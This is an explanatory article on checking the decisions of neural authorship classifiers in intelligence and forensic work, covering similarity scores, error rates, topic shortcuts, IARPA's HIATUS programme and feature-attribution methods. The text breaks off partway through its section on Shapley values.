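# Checkable explanations for language-model text classifiers in intelligence and forensic work

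## What does a text classifier decide, and how can it be right for the wrong reason?

A neural text classifier is a neural network that takes a text, or a pair of texts, and returns a label or a score. Spam filters work this way. Intelligence agencies and forensic examiners have a more demanding use for these classifiers, judging who wrote a text from the writing alone. *Trends and Challenges in Authorship Analysis* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks. Authorship attribution finds which of several or many people wrote a text, and authorship verification decides whether the same person wrote two texts.

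Neural classifiers do well on many authorship tests, but people find them hard to check. A classifier represents a text as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and an analyst cannot look up what each one means. IARPA's *Human Interpretable Attribution of Text using Underlying Structure (HIATUS) Program* (2022), a call for proposals from the US intelligence community's research agency, describes such systems as too complex for people to audit and requires explanations.

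### From two texts to a decision

In an invented case, someone posts an anonymous threat against the owner of a building firm on a local forum. The police suspect a subcontractor who has written on the same forum under his own name for years. An examiner gives a classifier the threat and forty of the suspect's known posts, and the classifier returns a similarity score of 0.83.

The score comes from a few steps, which Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) applied to 47 neural models in *AuthBench*. Software first splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and recalculates those numbers layer by layer, so that each token's list depends on the words around it. The software then averages the lists from the last layer into a single list for the whole text, called the text's embedding. The system also needs a single embedding for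 the suspect's forty posts, which it can get by averaging again or by giving some passages more weight than others.

The usual way to compare two embeddings *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of both lists keeps the result between −1 and 1. If embeddings had only two entries, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

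A cosine score of 0.83 measures how similar two texts are, not the probability that the suspect wrote the threat. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) classes cosine as a similarity-only method, which ignores how typical the shared features are. An examiner would want to know how typical they are, because two posts in ordinary forum English can resemble each other just because most people on the forum write that way.

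The score tracks authorship because of how the network is trained. Researchers collect pairs of texts with known authors and adjust the network so that embeddings of texts by the same person move together and embeddings of texts by different people move apart. Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues (2025), in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification*, trained their neural comparison systems this way on about 50,000 pairs from each of four collections. The training doesn't specify which properties of the texts should count, so it reinforces any property that separates same-author pairs from different-author pairs.

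Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold. It reports the same author if the score is above the threshold and different authors if it is below. Zeng and colleagues point out that where to set the threshold depends on which kind of mistake the user would rather make. To choose sensibly, the user needs two rates. The true accept rate is the share of same-author pairs that the system accepts, meaning it reports the same author, and the false accept rate is the share of different-author pairs that it accepts. The invented counts below are for a test with 1,000 pairs of each kind.

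| Threshold | Same-author pairs accepted | Different-author pairs accepted | True accept rate | False accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 750 | 30 | 75% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 500 | 5 | 50% | 0.5% |

The subcontractor's score of 0.83 counts as a match if the threshold is 0.80, but as a non-match if it is 0.90. In the top row, the system wrongly accepts 10 per cent of different-author pairs and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of same-author pairs. When these two error rates are equal, researchers call their shared value the equal error rate. The best verifier in Huang and colleagues' comparison, a general language model with no extra training on authorship, had an equal error rate of 7.6 per cent.

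Such rates can mislead anyone who searches a large collection. Suppose an analyst compares the threat with 100,000 forum accounts, one of which belongs to its author. At a threshold of 0.80, the system will probably accept the right account, along with some 3,000 wrong ones. *AuthBench* shows the same difficulty with real texts. The best model searched 21,808 candidates for another text by the same writer, and ranked one in its top five for only about a quarter of the queries.

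### Matching the subject instead of the writer

Suppose the subcontractor's known posts complain about unpaid invoices, and the anonymous threat also mentions unpaid invoices. An embedding that reflects subject matter will place the texts close together whoever wrote them, so any other subcontractor the firm owes money might score as high. The police already suspect this man because of the invoices. If the score depends on the invoices too, it will look like new evidence but only reflect what the police already knew.

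The shared subject is here a spurious signal, meaning a property that predicts the label in the available data but is no valid ground for the decision. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, put the statistical half of this into a formula. A label *y* and an attribute *a* form a spurious correlation when

P(*Y* = *y* | *A* = *a*) ≠ P(*Y* = *y*),

that is, when knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. If half of all training pairs share an author, but 80 per cent of the pairs on a common subject do, then a common subject predicts a common author. The formula alone is too generous, though. A rare misspelling that appears in both texts changes the probability as well, and most examiners would regard that as good evidence. The data cannot settle which attributes are spurious. Someone has to judge that from the question, and two people can easily write about the same debt.

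Subject and author are correlated because of how people write and how researchers collect their texts. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) gives an example from 319 posts by 30 students. A general-purpose embedding, built to capture meaning, did relatively well at telling pairs of posts by the same student from pairs by different students. The paper explains that students tended to post within one course, so two posts by one student were often about the same material. An embedding designed to ignore content did better still, which suggests that the posts also carried a signal of style.

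A classifier can still rely on topic in a test labelled cross-topic. Wang (2023), in *Authorship identification under domain shift*, cites a model that used only content words and scored almost perfectly on a benchmark advertised as cross-topic. Wang concludes that no stylistic feature is inherently independent of topic, and that how much topic affects a feature depends on how a system encodes and scores it and on which texts the test contains. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) concedes that it may not be possible to separate style from topic completely, even in embeddings trained on a deliberately wide range of authors. The same person will use more figures, dates and formal phrases when writing about invoices than when writing about football, and these are matters of both style and topic.

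### Two shortcuts that good test results concealed

Natural language inference is a different task, but researchers have studied its spurious signals closely. The classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers produced much of the data by reading a premise and writing one hypothesis for each label.

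Hurried workers fell into habits when writing hypotheses to go with given premises. Asked to contradict a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one wrote that she was *not* taking money for them. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of a contradiction. The task makes no sense without the premise, yet a simple classifier trained on the hypotheses alone labelled 67 per cent of test items correctly in one large dataset, SNLI, and about 53 per cent in another, MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35 per cent. The workers' habits also raised the scores of more serious models. One of the strongest at the time scored 86.5 per cent on SNLI overall, but only 72.7 per cent on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got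 wrong.

The other shortcut is word overlap. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a classifier can get this right by answering "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The same rule gives the wrong answer if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 examples in the MultiNLI training data that fit the rule and 261 that break it. They wrote a new test, HANS, in which the rule and two narrower versions of it fail half the time. BERT, then a leading language model, scored 84.1 per cent on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On the HANS items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, BERT and three other models mostly scored below 10 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

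The ordinary test could not have revealed this. Developers usually divide one collection at random, train on the larger part and test on the rest, so a shortcut is equally present in both parts, as *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) observes of fake-news detection. McCoy and colleagues also retrained BERT with 30,000 added examples of the HANS kind. The retrained model did very well on HANS, though it still failed on some sentence patterns that they had held back from training. Its accuracy on the ordinary test rose only from 84.1 to 84.4 per cent. The ordinary test therefore barely distinguished two versions of the model that differed greatly in their dependence on word overlap.

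The accept rates in the table above have the same weakness. If most same-author pairs in the test share a subject and most different-author pairs do not, a classifier that matches subjects will have excellent rates. The test would contain few pairs like the one the police may have, in which the texts were written by two different people angry about the same unpaid bills.

These studies used models that are now old, but newer models still have the problem. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large language models and a conventionally trained classifier on items with every noun removed, and measured how much of their accuracy above guessing they kept. The systems that answer directly all kept 36 to 72 per cent of it on MultiNLI, but 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI, whose writers composed hypotheses to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it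 answers, kept similar shares on both datasets, though it was tested on only 400 items from each. Because the models might have memorised MultiNLI, the researchers also assembled 368 new items from recent Wikipedia text. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses for most of them, and volunteers checked the labels. The eight language models held up better on the new items that imitated MultiNLI's style than on those written without its cues.

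Other evidence suggests that the strongest models depend less on such cues. On *JustLogic* (2025), a test of deductive reasoning, a crude rule based on word overlap and negation scores 71.8 per cent. On the items where this rule does not help, the weaker models score considerably lower than on the full test, while GPT-5.5 scores only slightly lower.

A shortcut in the data is a reason to suspect a model, but a particular model may not use it. Ravuru and Srivastava edited ten surface features out of MultiNLI texts and checked whether the output changed. BERT depended on nine of the features, while RoBERTa, a closely related model trained on the same examples for the task, depended on six.

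### Who bears the cost of an error

Intelligence analysts use authorship decisions to sort collections too large to read, both in counterintelligence and in work against what IARPA's *HIATUS* (2022) calls malicious online information campaigns. A false accept wastes an analyst's time and may leave the wrong person's name in a file. A false reject is harder to notice because nobody reads the relevant post after it is rejected.

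The stakes are higher for an investigator. In the forum case, a false accept could lead to a search of the wrong man's home while the person who made the threat remains free, and a false reject could clear the man who did make it. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) describes how forensic linguists, who apply the study of language to legal questions, appear as expert witnesses in disputes over authorship and threatening messages. A linguist who relies on a bad match risks their reputation and may mislead the court. A court can convict a defendant wrongly, or acquit one because it set aside sound evidence. Even a correct identification can do harm if someone misuses it, since some people write anonymously to stay safe.

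An analyst who intends to read every hit can reasonably set the threshold at 0.70. But an investigator may then receive a hit as a lead, and a lawyer may later present it as evidence. By then, people may have forgotten that the analyst chose the threshold for sorting.

### One decision or the whole model

Someone who asks why the classifier returned 0.83 wants one decision explained, including which properties of these texts raised the score and by how much. An explanation of the whole model describes its behaviour over many texts, including its error rates and how often a shared subject raises the score. *UNMASK* tests the whole model by averaging the effect of an edit over many examples. Zeng and colleagues instead calculate, for any single pair of texts, how much of the score comes from features that a reader can trace in the text.

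Whether a classifier relied on subject matter for one pair of texts is a separate question from how often it does so in general. A classifier that rarely relies on subject matter may have done so with these two texts, and one that relies on it heavily may have matched the subcontractor on his punctuation. His lawyer would want to know whether the score stays near 0.83 when someone removes the invoices from both texts. An agency deciding whether to buy the software would need results from the same test on thousands of pairs.

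## What must a non-expert be able to check?

The person who receives the score of 0.83 usually did not build the classifier and cannot inspect its inner workings. IARPA's 2022 HIATUS announcement required research teams to build systems that explain to such a user why documents probably do or do not share an author. Their proposals also had to state how to test those explanations.

### An analyst without linguistic training

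IARPA described two kinds of user. Non-expert analysts use explanations to understand why the system reached its result, flag spurious attributions and judge how confident to be in a match. Experts have advanced linguistic knowledge and carry out finely detailed authorship analyses. An expert who learns that two texts share an odd use of commas may already know whether that use is common, while a non-expert has only the texts, the explanation and whatever else the system supplies.

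The analyst's hardest task is flagging spurious attributions. An analyst can follow a clear explanation, feel confident in it and still accept a wrong attribution. To reject an attribution, the analyst needs information that could count against it.

IARPA also saw drawbacks in the alternatives to neural models. Manual analysis is slow and requires rare skills. Older statistical methods such as logistic regression show more of how they reach a result, but researchers must choose the features in advance, and the methods need a lot of writing from each author. Systems that count a fixed list of features chosen by linguists would be the easiest to check, since anyone could repeat the counts, but IARPA ruled out proposals that relied only on such a list. The teams therefore had to explain systems that learn at least some of their own features.

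The announcement also criticizes the usual form of explanation, which marks the text that a model "attends" to when it predicts a label. Marking text does not identify a linguistic feature. If a system highlights "whilst we await payment" in the threat, the match might rest on the choice of "whilst" over "while", the clause's position in the sentence or the mention of payment. The first two could be evidence of authorship, but the mention of payment again reflects only the shared subject.

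### Two suggested tests and a missing target

IARPA wanted explanations to give analysts confidence in a system's results, and suggested testing this with a ranking task. The system ranks documents by how likely they are to share an author with the query document. People then reorder the top documents using only the explanations, and the testers compare the accuracy of the two orders. If people move the right document up, the explanations have helped them correct the system.

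However, good reordering would not show that the explanations describe the classifier. A second program could compare the texts independently and list some real similarities, which might help people reorder the documents well even if the classifier had matched them by subject. Also, if documents by the same author in the test data tend to share a subject, an explanation that mentions the subject will improve people's accuracy for the wrong reason.

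Explanations should also help analysts act on the documents. HIATUS covers privacy as well as attribution, and its teams built systems that rewrite a text to hide its author. IARPA therefore suggested that people edit highly ranked documents to defeat attribution, presumably using the explanations as a guide. If an explanation lists "whilst" and long sentences as reasons for a match, and the match disappears when someone removes them, the classifier probably depended on those features or on something else the edits changed.

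IARPA proposed to measure the edits with the programme's privacy metrics, which record how much worse opposing teams' attribution systems perform on a rewritten document. Used unchanged, those metrics would show that the edited features matter to other teams' systems, but not that the system under test had used them.

IARPA set numerical targets for accuracy from the start. Each pair of figures below gives the required true accept rate and the false accept rate at which a system had to reach it.

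| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long texts (over 700 words) | 85% at 10% | 85% at 5% | 90% at 1% |
| Medium texts (about 100–200 words) | no target | 85% at 10% | 85% at 5% |
| Short texts (about 20–30 words) | no target | no target | 85% at 10% |
| Explanations | testers and teams design the measure | testers apply it | testers apply it |

Ranking had separate targets. For long texts in Phase 1, a system had to place another document by the same author in its top eight results 85 per cent of the time, and in first place 30 per cent of the time. By Phase 3 these targets rose to 95 and 80 per cent. IARPA reserved the right to change any of the targets.

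Even at a false accept rate of 1 per cent, a search of 100,000 accounts produces about 1,000 wrong matches. The analyst has to sort the right match from the wrong ones, and the explanations are supposed to help. IARPA set no numerical target for how well they should do this. It planned for the testers to present guidelines in the first month, for the teams to propose methods by the seventh and for everyone to have a final protocol by the eighteenth.

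### What IARPA has published since

Six organisations won contracts to lead teams, including the defence contractor Raytheon BBN and the University of Pennsylvania. According to IARPA's March 2024 fact sheet, the programme runs for 45 months from late 2022, three more than planned, with the first phase extended to 21 months. On that schedule, the protocol for explanations should have been ready by about the middle of 2024. In November 2025, IARPA's programme page still described the evaluation of explanations in the future tense and included neither a protocol nor any scores. Outsiders cannot tell from the page whether the testers adopted either of the suggested tests, or how any system's explanations performed.

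More has been published about the systems' accuracy. *Improved Authorship Attribution*, a paper from one of the teams, reports that its system achieved top performance in several official IARPA evaluations. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (2025) uses the English texts that IARPA released for development, but IARPA has not released the official test sets. The US General Services Administration's web page *Experiments* offers HIATUS systems free to federal agencies and their contractors, and reports that IARPA has already passed some of the programme's products to several agencies.

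The released data include a way to check whether a system matches documents by subject rather than by author. IARPA (2024) describes five collections of English documents, including board game reviews, instructions and science forum posts. Some of the documents come from the web, and recruited writers produced the rest to resemble them. In the cross-genre test, the system receives a writer's documents from one collection and must find the same person's documents in the others. If the query is a board game review, the documents it searches include board game reviews by other people, and a classifier that matches by subject will rank those too high.

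The same data contained another possible shortcut. The recruited writers submitted Word files, while the web documents began as HTML or Markdown. IARPA warns that the pattern of spaces and line breaks left after conversion may reveal a document's original format. The queries and the documents to be found all came from recruited writers, and most of the other documents came from the web, so a classifier could have narrowed the search by matching white space. Few analysts would notice such a signal by reading, and an explanation in terms of style would not mention it. IARPA suggests that users of the data even out the spacing. The version described in IARPA (2025) already does this and also straightens curly quotation marks.

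### What analysts already have to explain

Intelligence analysts had to justify their judgements long before they used neural classifiers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Three of the directive's nine standards for analytic work are directly relevant to an authorship match.

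The first concerns sources and methods. Analysts must identify what a judgement is based on and describe anything that affects its quality, including possible deception. For the forum threat, that would include how the classifier performs on texts of this length, how old the suspect's posts are and whether someone could have imitated him.

Another standard requires analysts to express uncertainty and explain its causes. The directive sets fixed terms for probability, with "likely" meaning 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent. An analyst who mistook the cosine score of 0.83 for a probability would write that the subcontractor "very likely" wrote the threat. The wording would comply with the directive, but the score would not support it. A single number from a classifier gives neither the likelihood of an event nor the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. The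 directive treats these as separate and forbids combining them in one sentence.

Analysts must also distinguish evidence from assumptions, and explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong. The word "whilst" in the threat is evidence, but analysts are assuming that the suspect wrote all forty posts on his account and that people write threats in the same style as ordinary posts. If his brother sometimes used the account, the match would point to their household rather than to the suspect specifically.

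Directive 203 does not cover purely law enforcement information, so it would bind an intelligence analyst but not the examiner in the forum case. ODNI has amended the directive since 2015 and still listed it in *Intelligence Community Directives* in April 2026.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Directive 505, extends these duties to AI. It requires agencies to design AI so that staff can follow the analytic standards where relevant. Staff must be able to review, challenge and reject AI findings, and they remain accountable for conclusions drawn with AI's help. The directive does not specifically require a system to explain each output, but an analyst who has only a score and a label can do little to challenge them except redo the comparison by hand.

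This directive's provisions on risk refer to NSM-25, a national security memorandum of October 2024. President Trump rescinded and replaced that memorandum in June 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The new memorandum, NSPM-11, orders new policy on governing AI in national security systems, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy campaign group EPIC, objects that NSPM-11 gives agencies little idea of how to protect people's rights, whereas the framework issued with NSM-25 set out concrete steps.

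A law that Congress amended in December 2025 now requires the intelligence community to have standards for testing AI models in proportion to risk (the law is reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, 2026). The standards must cover performance, transparency and accountability. The common uses listed in the law are machine translation and object detection and recognition, and it does not mention authorship.

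Intelligence agencies are still working out how to cite and evaluate AI output. Federal News Network reports that a sourcing standard now covers how intelligence officers should cite the output of classification models. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* quotes the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, as saying that analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite insights obtained with AI. Even when a citation shows that a classifier produced the match, the reader still has to find out whether the basis for the match was sound.

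### Faithful, plausible, traceable, verifiable

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes more general principles. It says a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. The system's intended users should be able to understand these explanations, which should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. A classifier developed on long reviews might break this last principle if someone applied it to a 25-word threat.

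NIST distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. If a system accurately explains that it matched two texts because both mention unpaid invoices, that explanation gives the analyst a good reason to reject the match.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) and argued that people's opinions of an explanation cannot establish its faithfulness, because people do not know how the model reached its output.

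*IXAM* (Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) presents an authorship tool that maps a classifier's embeddings, placing writers with similar embeddings close together. The user zooms in on the area around the disputed text. A language model then describes the style shared by up to ten writers in that area, another program counts their grammatical features, and the tool highlights examples in the disputed texts. Three graduate students examined a classifier's matches with this tool and with an older one that gives fixed explanations. The style features they thought relevant overlapped by 38 per cent when they used the new tool and 3 per cent when they used the old one.

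The paper takes this agreement as a sign of plausibility, but warns that the explanations may be unfaithful because the tool constructs them after the prediction. The descriptions list what nearby writers have in common, but don't show which shared property placed those writers close together on the map. In the paper's worked example, the classifier matches an unknown writer to one of three candidates, and the explanation lists exclamation marks, expressions of uncertainty, direct address and quotation. The unknown writer and the chosen candidate also both post about software and phone apps, while the other two candidates mostly write about other things. The developers trained the classifier to favour style over topic, so style may well have decided the match, but the explanation doesn't show whether it did. Alshomary and colleagues suggest editing the features in the texts to see whether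 the prediction changes.

The features can also be hard to check. Earlier work within HIATUS, *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024), describes documents with phrases such as "tone is friendly" and "style is declarative". To test these phrases, the researchers mixed five that their method chose for a document with five that it rated a poor fit, and asked people how well each applied. People judged that the chosen phrases fitted better overall, but that the others sometimes applied too. Whether a tone is friendly is partly a matter of opinion, so a second reader cannot settle whether the first was right.

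Zeng and colleagues exclude such descriptions by requiring features to be traceable, meaning that their values rest on evidence in the text that anyone can reproduce. The number of semicolons per thousand words qualifies. They give formality as an example of a feature that isn't traceable, because reasonable people can disagree about how formal a text is. They also want explanations to be faithful, since a correct count may not have influenced the score. Their own system combines counts of grammatical features with a neural correction.

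In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone make a better decision only to the extent that it lets that person verify the system's answer. In an ideal case from arithmetic, a program reports that 8,633 is not prime and gives the factors 89 and 97, and anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying them. The explanation need not even be faithful, because the check doesn't depend on how the program found the factors.

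Features shared by two texts don't prove that one person wrote both, so an analyst can confirm every feature in an explanation and still accept the wrong author. This may be one reason why Bao, Baumler and colleagues, in *Who's the Author?*, found no gain in overall accuracy from any of the explanations they gave to 95 people.

### Four questions about the same match

An analyst who reads an explanation of the forum match has four separate things to find out:

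- Is the feature in the texts?
- Is it unusual among the people who might have written them?
- Did the model use it?
- Does it support the conclusion that one person wrote both?

Suppose the explanation is "both texts write 'whilst'". The analyst can search for the word and find it once in the threat and in nine of the suspect's forty posts. This needs no training and no trust in the system. The analyst can also read the surrounding sentences to see whether the suspect was quoting somebody else, and search for "while" to see how often he writes that instead.

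The analyst needs reference data to judge whether "whilst" is unusual, because searching the two sets of texts cannot show this. Reference data here means comparable texts by people who could have written the threat, and somebody has to decide who those people are. The word is much stronger evidence of who wrote the threat if only 20 of the forum's 2,000 members use it than if 600 do, but the explanation reads the same in both cases.

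A conveniently available collection of writing may not represent the possible suspects. In the first phase of HIATUS, about 1 per cent of the recruited writers lived in the United Kingdom and 51 per cent had a graduate degree. "Whilst" is much more common in British than in American English. If the forum is British, counting the word in the HIATUS writing would make it look rarer than it is among the possible suspects, which would make the match look stronger than it is.

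To learn whether the model used the word, someone has to test the model, for example by changing "whilst" to "while" throughout and running the comparison again. If the score stays at 0.83, the word made little difference, however rare it is. If the score falls to 0.79, the analyst also needs to know how much it changes after other small edits that should not matter. A person who has only the printed explanation cannot run these tests.

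Even if the word is rare on the forum and the score depends on it, two people from the same family or trade might both use it, and someone who wanted to incriminate the subcontractor could have copied it from his posts. The explanation may also omit differences, such as the threat being full of semicolons when his posts have none. To judge how strong the match is as evidence, the analyst needs the classifier's results on similar texts whose authors are known, including pairs of texts by different people who share a background and a grievance.

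Reading the texts is not enough to check the explanation "both are formal," because one reader may call the threat formal for its lack of contractions while another calls it informal for its insults. The analyst could count contractions instead, which anyone can repeat, but that would check a different explanation, one that seems to describe the writing less fully. Until someone defines a measure of formality, nobody can say how many forum members write formally.

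Testing the model is also harder here. Rewriting the threat in an informal style would change its vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation at once, so a lower score would not show which change mattered. The shared formality may also come from the subject, unpaid invoices, rather than from the writer.

Finally, the explanation might be a heat map, which colours each word by its supposed contribution to the score. Suppose "invoices" and "unpaid" are darkest, and "whilst" is a little paler. The analyst can see that these words are in the texts, but the colours do not show which property of each word affected the score. IARPA objected to highlighted text for this reason. The colour of "whilst" could reflect its spelling, its meaning or the kind of clause it introduces. The map also does not show how many other forum members use the same words.

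A heat map does indicate whether the model used a word, which is useful to a non-expert. An analyst without linguistic training can see that a match based on "invoices" may only reflect a shared subject, and would be right to distrust it, provided that the colours describe the model correctly. The analyst learns less if the subject words are pale, because the method may have missed their influence or credited it to other words. The analyst cannot detect either error by looking at the map.

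## How do feature-attribution methods score words?

Feature-attribution methods give each word or other input feature a score for its contribution to the model's output. A heat map shows these scores as colours. Most come from four families of methods. Each family measures a slightly different kind of contribution, so two correct calculations can give the same word different scores.

We can compare most of these methods using a simplified version of the forum case. In this version, only two words in the threat affect the score, "whilst" and "invoice", and the suspect's posts stay unchanged. The score is 0.7 when the threat contains both words, 0.6 with only "invoice", 0.3 with only "whilst" and 0.1 with neither.

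### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest method deletes a word, runs the classifier again and records the change:

Δ*ᵢ* = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* without word *i*)

Here *F*(*x*) is the score for the full text *x*. "Whilst" gets 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and "invoice" gets 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Each number is how much the score falls when only that word is deleted. Scoring every word in a 200-word threat takes 201 runs of the classifier, one for the full text and one for each deletion.

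In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied this method to classifiers that judge whether a film review is favourable. They measured how much deleting each word changed the log-probability of the correct label. Some words had negative scores, meaning the classifier did better without them. One was "bonehead", in a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

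The deletion scores of individual words may not add up to their combined effect. The two words together raise the classifier's score by 0.6, from 0.1 to 0.7, but their deletion scores total only 0.5 because each word matters less when the other is present. In an extreme case, the threat contains both "invoice" and "payment", and either word alone produces the same score as both together. Deleting just one then changes nothing, so each gets a deletion score of zero. Li and colleagues also trained a program to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision, which would identify such a pair.

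### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when an input changes very slightly. Because a word can't change slightly, software computes the gradient for the list of numbers that the network uses to represent it. One forward and one backward run through the network give the gradients for every token in the text.

Each token then has a list of gradients, which the software must reduce to one number. It can take the list's length as a vector, calculated as for the embeddings in the cosine formula. Lengths are never negative, so they don't show whether a word raised or lowered the score. The software can also multiply each gradient by the matching number in the token's embedding and add up the products, which keeps the sign.

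A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes to the input, so it can understate a word's importance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as an input *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if *x* were 0. For the same reason, "invoice" could get a low score when it has already made a classifier certain.

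Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path. The user chooses a baseline *x′*, an input that stands for the absence of information. The software moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text, calculates the gradient at each step, averages the results and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IG*ᵢ*(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ*] dα

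The symbol α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. The scores always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), the difference between the text's score and the baseline's, a property known as completeness. Integrated gradients thus show how much each input contributed to that difference. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5 per cent of the exact total, though a translation system needed up to 1,000.

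The scores depend on the baseline. For example, a model with two inputs might have the output *F* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, which equals 1 at the point (1, 1). The gradient for *x*₁ is *x*₂, and the gradient for *x*₂ is *x*₁.

- From the baseline (0, 0), both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. Each gradient therefore also rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. Each input has travelled a distance of 1, so the scores are 0.5 and 0.5.
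- From the baseline (1, 0), *x*₁ never moves, so its score is 0. The gradient for *x*₂ equals *x*₁, which is 1 all the way, so *x*₂ gets 1.

Both pairs of scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, so their sums cannot show which baseline is right. If the inputs stood for "unpaid" and "invoice", one heat map would colour both words equally and the other would colour only "invoice", because its baseline already includes "unpaid".

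For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all zeros. They acknowledge that this is not a valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so zero naturally represents a complete lack of importance. They used this baseline to examine a classifier that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need. The classifier had learned sensible cues, such as "how many" for a number, but it also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

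They justified integrated gradients by axioms because they could not find an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution from a badly behaved model. Researchers have since tried to do so by planting known shortcuts in training data. Others found counterexamples to some of the original claims that only this method satisfies the axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that it is unique under several other sets of axioms. The user still has to choose the baseline.

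### LIME's local linear model

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs nothing from the classifier except its scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to imitate a complicated classifier near one text with a simple weighted sum:

*g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*z*ₘ

Each *zᵢ* is 1 if word *i* is present and 0 if it is missing. The software deletes random sets of words from the text, often thousands of times, and runs the classifier on each altered version. It then chooses the weights *w* that minimise

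Σ π(*z*) [*F*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]², with π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²),

where *D* is the distance between the altered version and the original. Versions close to the original therefore count for more. The user limits how many words may have a weight, so that the explanation stays short. The result answers the question of which simple sum of words best imitates the classifier around this text.

In the forum example, suppose the full threat has a weight of 1, each version missing one word has 0.5, and the version missing both has 0.1. The best fit then gives "whilst" a score of 0.12 and "invoice" 0.42. If the weights fall very steeply with distance, the scores approach the deletion scores of 0.1 and 0.4. The user sets this steepness through σ, and that choice affects the explanation, much as the choice of baseline does for integrated gradients.

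Ribeiro and colleagues explained a decision by a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered versions of the input. Explaining an image network's decision took about ten minutes. They also examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME gave high scores to "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

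### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For a text, the method starts with no words, adds them one at a time and records how much each addition changes the score. It then averages over every possible order:

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*F*(*S* with *i*) − *F*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of words that excludes word *i*, |*S*| is the number of words in that set, and *M* is the number of words in the text. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the text's words in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*.

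| Order | "whilst" adds | "invoice" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "whilst" first | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| "invoice" first | 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.45 |

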